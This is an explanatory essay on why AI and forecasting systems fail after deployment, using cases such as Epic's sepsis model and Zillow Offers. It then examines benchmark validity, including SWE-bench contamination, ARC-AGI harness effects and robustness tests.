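Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sells a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the program scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it did so 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

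The obvious explanation is that the program generalised poorly to a new hospital, though a useful program could in principle produce the same miss rate. Suppose it flags 70 of 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and doctors prevent sepsis in 55 of those 70 by treating them early. Of the 45 patients who still develop sepsis, 30 had no alert, so the program seems to have missed 67% of cases. Prevention on this scale is implausible, but only a silent run, in which doctors don't see the alerts, or a randomised trial could rule it out.

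The program may also have relied on a shortcut. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that it did little better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. A patient's record shows the tests and treatments that doctors have ordered, and a program can learn to base its predictions on them. Its predictions then partly reflect what doctors already suspect, so it looks accurate without giving them an early warning.

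### Zillow Offers

The US property company Zillow used price forecasts to decide what to pay for homes, which it then tried to resell. Michigan Public (2021) reported that in the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes, sold only 3,032 and lost about $304 million on the programme. Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow found it too hard to forecast prices more than about six months ahead.

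Barton describes a case of poor generalisation, but the other failures may have contributed. Errors about individual kitchens and roofs largely cancel out over thousands of homes, but the homes all depended on the same housing market, so a wrong forecast for that market would not cancel out.

Zillow's offers also influenced which homes it bought. Suppose half of its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. The forecasts are right on average, so they would pass a silent test. But if owners accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, Zillow overpays by an average of $12,000 on the homes it buys. To check for this, Zillow could have compared its errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused.

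Zillow's forecasts may have moved prices too. The company publishes estimates of home values across the United States, called Zestimates. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used updates to the algorithm as a natural experiment and found that asking and selling prices responded to the Zestimate, which in turn responded to them. In their simulations, disturbances soon faded, but in some theoretical models such a loop can make prices erratic. The study examined published estimates, not Zillow's offers, so it does not establish how much of the $304 million loss came from feedback.

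### Is it all distribution shift?

A sceptic could object that these failures are all distribution shift under different names. For self-affecting events, researchers largely agree. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that performative prediction can be understood as a shift in response to using a model, and Gower-Winter and colleagues treat performative drift as a special case of drift. Fybish and Susnjak divide shifts into exogenous ones, such as an ageing population, and endogenous ones, such as a triage program that changes when patients come to hospital.

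The objection is weaker for linked events, because they can ruin a bank without any shift. Treating each year of lending as a single case would put the links inside the case, but it would also leave a bank that has ten years of records with ten cases rather than 10,000, which restates the fact that its loans are not independent.

Telling the failures apart matters because they need different remedies. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, complains that most definitions of drift ignore which part of the process has changed. In his simulations, drifts with different causes produced different patterns of errors. Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, list drift, strategic behaviour and acting on predictions as separate obstacles, although they say their categories overlap.

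More historical data can fix poor generalisation if the data include the new conditions, as they did for Google Flu Trends in 2009. Ten more seasons of matches in full stadiums would not have improved a football forecast for matches in empty ones. When loans are linked, a bank learns more from another ten years of records than from another 10,000 loans in the same year, and it may gain most by lending less to borrowers who would all default together.

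When a forecast affects the event it predicts, more records made under the same model may not help. With a million more loans at the 5% forecast, the lender would learn very precisely that 8% of those borrowers default, but not how many would default at a forecast of zero. It would learn more from a small experiment with different forecasts.

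## Why success on a narrow benchmark can hide these failures

Experiments like these are slow and costly, so people who choose an AI system often look at its benchmark scores instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. To get from "this model has a high score" to "this model is able in general", one needs five premises:

1. The test cases represent the cases the model will meet in use.
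2. The score reflects the ability in the benchmark's name, rather than leaked answers, faulty questions or training aimed at the test.
3. The average score describes single cases.
4. Skill at the tested tasks predicts skill at similar tasks.
5. A fixed set of tasks can stand for a world that reacts to what the model does.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that many were meant to measure abilities, such as reasoning, whose definitions researchers dispute. Without an agreed definition, nobody can show that a set of questions covers the ability. Only about 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, which matter even for large benchmarks. With 500 independent tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error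 of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

### Whether the tasks resemble the work

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 tasks. Each comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. It passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests.

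Accepting a change to a real project involves more than running tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) written by AI agents. They looked at 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. If that share held across the benchmark, a score of 60% would mean an acceptable repair for about 30% of the problems.

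The maintainers covered only three of the 12 projects, and the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after criticism. METR therefore did not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and its study is better evidence about how to interpret the score than about any such limit.

The tasks are also small. In METR's sample, the human repairs changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in the work METR examined for an earlier study. A high score on small repairs in well-known Python projects is weak evidence that a system can make a large change to a company's private code.

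### Leaked answers and faulty questions

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

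In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests worked only if the new code contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description did not mention. For example, one human repair had solved three problems, but the task described only one, so models fixed that problem and failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had other faults.

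If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But models did have inside knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

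To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce parts of some original repairs or task descriptions. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID. These examples show that answers had leaked, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added to any score.

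Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, so together they can make very different models look equal. Suppose a benchmark has 418 sound tasks and 82 faulty ones. Model A solves 400 of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones. Model B solves 340 sound tasks and 60 faulty ones, because it has memorised what the tests require. Both score 80%, although A solves 96% of the sound tasks and B only 81%. A would probably do better on a new project, where B could not rely on memorised answers.

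These are OpenAI's own findings, and OpenAI competes on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that leaks can make rivals look better, which would give OpenAI a strategic reason to drop it. Still, OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, and its findings also implicate its own model. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. The 82 faulty tasks OpenAI found make up 16% of the benchmark, and it left 362 tasks unaudited. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

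OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which was already gaining users. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, adopted it for its public dashboard (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the date of the withdrawal as 8 July 2026.

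In the second audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

A score of 80.3% means the leading model passed about 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, and the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI had earlier found that leaks were rarer in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified. The rise from 23% to 80% surely includes real progress, but the audit makes it hard to say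 how much.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks once and score 80%. The first has an 80% chance of solving any task, while the second always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. A company that needs the same task done ten times would get ten successes from the first model only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). It would get either ten successes or none from the second, depending on the task. Distinguishing the two models requires running each benchmark task repeatedly.

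An average score can also hide how rarely a model finishes a whole job. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Briefcase to resemble office work more closely. The benchmark has 91 private tasks in four projects, each spanning several simulated weeks. The model must search through company documents, spreadsheets, thousands of emails and tens of thousands of chat messages, some of them contradictory, and produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. Graders check the result against a list of criteria.

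*Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, June 2026) reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 met 56% of all criteria, which gives a very different impression of the same work than the 3% figure does.

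The 3% is low partly because the scoring is strict. A small chance of missing each criterion adds up over a task, just as small error rates per step do. Artificial Analysis gave no human score, so the result doesn't show that consultants would meet every criterion more often. It does show that a client who needed everything to be right could rarely have used the work unchecked.

Success rates also varied with the kind of criterion. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria they could satisfy from the instructions alone, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Weak models often missed files or handed in nothing usable. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the stronger models as failing "more quietly", because they met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered over several sources. A manager would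 notice a missing report, but might well approve a polished one with a wrong figure in it. MYCIN's advice on cholera was also dangerous because its errors were easy to miss.

Newer models have since overtaken Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July, mainly by meeting more criteria and producing better analysis. By November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with a rating of 1,813 and Claude Fable 5.1 eighth with 1,669. These are Elo ratings, which, as in chess, rate each competitor relative to the others. The 3% is now out of date, but the ratings alone can't replace it because they don't measure how often a model gets everything right.

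### Jagged intelligence

A person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Employers rely on this when they take a good degree as a sign that someone will learn a new job quickly. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell argues that the same inference fails for AI. The term describes a system that excels at some problems but fails at others that a person would consider similar.

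In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant facts to school arithmetic problems. In a problem about picking kiwis, for instance, they added that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. All of the models did substantially worse, although the added facts didn't change the answers. Those models are now old, so the study illustrates jaggedness but doesn't measure how much of it remains.

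In The Yale Review, Mitchell also gives a reason why tests designed for humans mislead when machines take them. Bar exam designers could assume that no candidate had memorised a large part of the internet. A law graduate who answers 200 questions correctly can't have seen all of them before, so they probably understand some law. A language model might have seen many near-copies, which would make its score weaker evidence that it could advise a client.

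In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it apologises again and brings back the first.

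Sutskever suggested that developers cause part of the gap between a model's benchmark scores and its performance elsewhere. When they choose tasks for reinforcement learning, they want good scores at release, so they take inspiration from the benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to. This can raise scores even if no benchmark answers leak into the training data. If the model also generalises poorly, it will do well on tasks like those in the benchmark and worse on others.

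Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

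If two students do about equally well in a contest but one practised a hundred times as long, the other is probably more talented, and talent carries over to new work better than memorised techniques do. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability when it follows a lot of practice. The analogy with models is imperfect, because a student who spends 10,000 hours on contests has less time for everything else, while a developer can train the same model on contests, law and accounting. With enough variety, that training may cover most of what users want.

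Sutskever offered this as an expert's judgement, without measurements. He called it a possible explanation and said he was not sure. When Patel asked what the second student had that the first lacked, he answered "the 'it' factor", which names the difference but doesn't explain it. He also runs a company that is betting on new research rather than larger versions of current methods, so he has an interest in the diagnosis, though that doesn't make it wrong.

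### A fixed test and a world that reacts

The tasks in a benchmark stay the same whatever the model answers. This makes comparisons fair, but it leaves out the effects that matter most when predictions change events.

Suppose a lender's borrowers default at a rate of 6% plus 0.4 times the rate the lender forecasts, so that 8% default when it forecasts 5%. An engineer makes a benchmark from loans issued under the 5% forecast and tests three new forecasts on it.

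| Forecast | Average squared error on the benchmark | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0736 | 0.0837 |
| 10% | 0.0740 | 0.0900 |
| 0% | 0.0800 | 0.0600 |

The benchmark ranks the 0% forecast last, but that forecast has the lowest error in use. If the lender would rather have a forecast that comes true, it should choose 10%, which the benchmark doesn't rank first either.

Even AA-Briefcase, which imitates several weeks of connected work, does not test how a model deals with the consequences of its own earlier actions. The tasks in a project share files, but the model does each one in a separate run and never has to build on its earlier work. An analyst who gets the costs wrong in the first week may base the third week's budget on them, and then has to explain the mistake to the board in the sixth. On AA-Briefcase, the model would fail a few criteria on the first task,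 and the error would not affect later ones. A benchmark can carry consequences forward, as KellyBench does with losses from earlier bets, but that requires a simulated world rather than a list of tasks.

The use of a benchmark can also affect how well it works. Once a score matters for sales, developers work to raise it, which can weaken the link between the score and the ability it was meant to measure. SWE-bench Pro may have been a better guide in its first month, when few developers had a reason to prepare for it, than after it became the recommended standard.

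### When scores rise together

None of this makes benchmark scores worthless. If they reflected only leaks and narrow practice, a model's score on one benchmark would be a poor guide to its score on another. In fact, scores on many benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes use of this by giving each model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score is then

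1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope α is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 20 points below it 12%. To the extent that one number per model accounts for its scores on dozens of benchmarks, those scores must have something in common.

AA-Briefcase is a good check on whether leaked answers explain high benchmark scores, because its tasks were new and private. When it came out in June 2026, models that ranked higher on Artificial Analysis's general index mostly did better on it too. Leaked answers can't explain that overall pattern. Two Google models did worse than their general rank suggested, while MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.2 did better. Later comparisons would be less convincing, because Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase to the index in September.

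Forecasting research also gives reason to doubt that a low benchmark score shows a lasting limit of AI. In a 2026 study, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The study is less useful for deciding what a high score means, because it measures progress largely by the same kind of score.

Benchmark makers have also fixed some of the weaknesses. In the September update, Artificial Analysis dropped a science test that had become so easy that it no longer separated the leading models, and gave more weight to private tests "to prevent gaming". FrontierCode 2.0, one of the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis now runs, grades changes to code by whether a maintainer would accept them. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index includes a check of whether a model keeps to its decision when someone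 moves or rewords the options. These changes address leaks, unrealistic grading and sensitivity to wording, but the benchmarks still use a fixed set of tasks.

Mitchell's jaggedness is compatible with Epoch AI's common factor, because models' scores can agree across benchmarks even when each model fails on unexpected problems. Suppose one model scores 90% on both of two benchmarks and another scores 60% on both. The two benchmarks agree perfectly, yet the better model still fails a tenth of the problems, and these could be ones no person would expect it to fail, such as a sum with an irrelevant fact about small kiwis. The common factor therefore helps a buyer choose between models, but it is much less help in deciding which of the chosen model's answers to check.

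A common factor also need not be a single underlying ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Similarly, newer models are trained with more computing power, more data and more practice on every popular type of task, and this alone would make their scores on different tasks rise together. Separating these explanations would require comparing models of the same age and similar cost, or testing skills that nobody had trained for.

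Agreement among benchmarks also cannot show how a model will perform in a setting that none of them contains. Suppose learner drivers take ten written tests on the rules of the road. Their scores will agree closely because all ten tests draw on the same knowledge, and an eleventh would add little. Someone would have to test some of those learners on ice to find out how well the scores predict who can control a car there. Artificial Analysis similarly cautions that its own index, which combines nine benchmarks, "may not apply directly to every use case". A lender whose forecasts affect its borrowers would need a trial in which several models' forecasts set real interest rates. If the models' ranking in such trials kept matching their ranking on the index, the lender would have good reason to trust the index next time.

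## Measuring generalisation and sensitivity to small changes

Researchers test how a system handles change by altering something on purpose and measuring how much its score moves. A lower score means something different in each kind of test. Researchers have collected new data, altered the numbers in a problem, invented games with unfamiliar rules and put typos in the questions, and some have just asked the same question again.

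### New data, similar or different

ImageNet is a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on this new set, called ImageNetV2, than on the original test set.

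The ranking of the programs stayed nearly the same on the new photographs, and each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The programs with the highest old scores therefore did not lose the most. They should have if, as some suspected, developers had spent years tuning their programs to the old test photographs.

In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the loss to chance errors in how the new photographs were selected. To make the new photographs as easy as the old ones, Recht and colleagues had asked several people whether each photograph showed its category, then matched the share of yes votes across the two sets. But a photograph that 70% of people would recognise gets at least nine votes out of ten about 15% of the time. Photographs that scored high by chance made the new set harder than its votes indicated. After Engstrom and colleagues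 corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points remained unexplained.

The steady relation between old and new scores suggested a better way to measure robustness. A program may do well on new data just because it is good at everything. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − β(accuracy on the old data)

where β is a curve fitted to many ordinary programs. It gives the accuracy on the new data that one would expect from a program's old score. Taori and colleagues compared 204 programs and found that most techniques meant to make programs robust gave them little or no effective robustness. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped.

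The best-known success came a year later with CLIP, an OpenAI program that learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the web. CLIP and an older program, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2 and 60.2% on sketches of the same kinds of objects, while ResNet-101 scored 64.3% and 25.2%. If ResNet-101 is typical of older programs with the same ImageNet score, CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points on ImageNetV2 and 35 on sketches.

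In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's advantage mainly to the variety of its training pictures. This makes the 35-point lead over ResNet-101 harder to interpret. The web contains many sketches, so CLIP may have generalised no further than ResNet-101 and scored higher because the test images were more like its training pictures.

WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in practice. In one, a program learns to find tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. A standard program was right 93% of the time on slides from the familiar hospitals and 70% of the time on slides from the new one. Training methods designed to handle such differences mostly did no better than ordinary training.

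Miller and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data rose together for many shifts, but the link was weak for these tissue slides. When the link is weak, the curve β predicts little about accuracy on unfamiliar data, so effective robustness loses its meaning. A hospital therefore can't assume that the program that scores best elsewhere will also score best on its own slides.

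### The same problem with different numbers

The Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, such as the size of some kiwis, also ran a milder test, GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which changed only names and numbers. They turned 100 school problems into templates and made 50 versions of each. A pupil who understands one version can solve the others, so a model that does worse on the new versions may have memorised the originals.

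Most models did score lower on average. Their scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test. The best and worst scores differed by over 12 points for Google's small model Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could explain gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, whatever numbers it contains, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores would differ by about 18 points. Ivanova and colleagues made a similar objection in 2025.

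The lower averages are better evidence of memorisation, although larger numbers can also make a sum harder. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test and so one of the most relevant today, lost almost no accuracy when only names and numbers changed.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple with some of the same members published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which made puzzles longer instead of changing their details. One was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

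Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium length, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on longer ones. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even when given the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same length.

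*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Alex Lawsen soon wrote with the model Claude Opus, objected that the models had to list every move but could write at most about 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). At ten tokens per move, a 13-disc puzzle would need about 82,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models did well at 15 discs.

The other objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had included these unsolvable cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

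Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the tests with solvable river crossings, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. His objection about length is weaker, because a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which is well within the models' output limits. Models in the 2025 study still had trouble at around eight discs when asked for only a few moves at a time.

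The collapse doesn't by itself show a limit on reasoning, because small errors compound. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% with ten and 0.03% with 13. But a constant accuracy per move doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

Comparing results across puzzles is more informative about generalisation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The number of moves can't explain this difference. The Apple researchers suspected that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

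### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a rule it has not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as colouring in every enclosed space, and apply it to a new grid.

People do well on these puzzles, though the slogan "easy for humans" overstates how well. LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on ARC-AGI-1, and the average score on the harder public set was about 64%. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so a panel can score 100% even when none of its members does. The average tester solved about 60%.

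ARC-AGI-1 defeated language models for years, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it in July 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose even faster:

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

The December figure comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, and the July figures come from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The last figure comes from the developer's own table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

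Models have probably both become better at finding unfamiliar rules and become more familiar with puzzles of this type. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini model's written reasoning used the benchmark's mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt hadn't included it. The format was therefore familiar to the model, even though the hidden puzzles were still new.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format to small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and loses points for using more actions than people need. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, while Claude Opus 5 led in July with 30.2%.

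### One model, two scores

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

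| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's preferred harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. The preferred harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

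Astra worked out the new rules in the other harness, so an inability to do that can't explain most of its errors in the Standard harness. It had trouble carrying what it had learned from one move to the next.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. This left GPT-5.6 Sol with its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

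This also casts doubt on some diagnoses of what models lack. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and had AI agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. That is a sensible way to find errors, but the recordings don't show whether a model failed to form a plan or formed one and lost it.

Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but it is right that its products keep their reasoning, so the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer would use. It is also closer to how people played, since the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers, and argues that a system with truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games by keeping its own notes. Chollet told The Decoder, in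 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that different settings raise "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if developers report the settings and the cost.

The most widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from two different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, still a very large improvement for models released in the same year.

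The human figures need similar care. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it, which excludes anyone who gave up. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%. By that estimate, Astra did far better than a typical person, at least in games with fixed rules and goals.

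### The same question in different words

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity to wording by changing questions from standard tests in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos or emotional phrases, putting quotation marks around the text, or paraphrasing.

Let Y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly in a given wording and 0 if it doesn't. Over all questions and wordings, the variance of Y splits into two parts:

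Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item measures how much the model's success rate differs between questions. V_prompt is the average variance between wordings of the same question. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total:

Π = V_prompt / Var(Y)

Suppose a model gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half right in six wordings out of ten. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance between wordings is zero for the first half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Averaged over all questions, V_prompt is therefore 0.12, and Π is 75%. If the model instead got 80% of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording, it would have the same accuracy but a Π of zero.

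The score was mostly around one half for the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and above a quarter for the commercial models.

Because Π is a share, a very good model can get a bad score. A model that is always right on 96% of questions and right half the time on the other 4% has a Π of 51%. One that is always right on 50%, always wrong on 40% and right half the time on 10% has a Π of only 10%, although wording affects more than twice as many of its answers. Romanou and colleagues recognise a related effect in tests that have become easy, where few consistently hard questions remain and wording accounts for most of the differences. A buyer would learn more from the number of points lost:

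| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged words or spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or new lines | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added phrases or roles | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Average | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change of its kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests, so a typical change does less harm. Not all of the changes are small, since the default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error. Romanou and colleagues had an AI judge check 2,400 altered questions, and it found only five with crucial information lost or changed. Three experts who checked a smaller sample mostly agreed with it. These checks show that the questions still had the same answers, but not that people would answer them equally well.

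The comparison between the two models is less reliable. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than customers would see if they let it reason at length. But more reasoning might not help much. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its steps, its average loss from three kinds of word damage fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Romanou and colleagues also ran each wording only once. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly whatever the wording, its answers will still differ between wordings by chance, and V_prompt will include all of that variation. They therefore treat V_prompt as an upper limit on sensitivity to wording. To separate sensitivity from chance, they would have to run each wording several times and subtract the variation between repeats.

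Chance may also contribute to the most quoted result, that a single change of wording reorders the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models, and it counts a swap between two models with nearly equal scores as a reordering. Padding the questions with quotation marks or new lines changed the ranking most, while splitting words hardly affected it. A buyer who chooses between close competitors based on one wording risks choosing the worse model, but the 63% doesn't mean that weak models regularly overtake strong ones.

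### Asking again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November, looks for failures on easy tasks. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 prompts in families of four, and each family consists of an original and three close variants.

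The researchers asked each question several times and scored the answers in two ways. The usual metric, pass@4, counts a prompt as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds, while the stricter pass^4 requires all four to succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 99.99% on pass@4 and 66% on pass^4.

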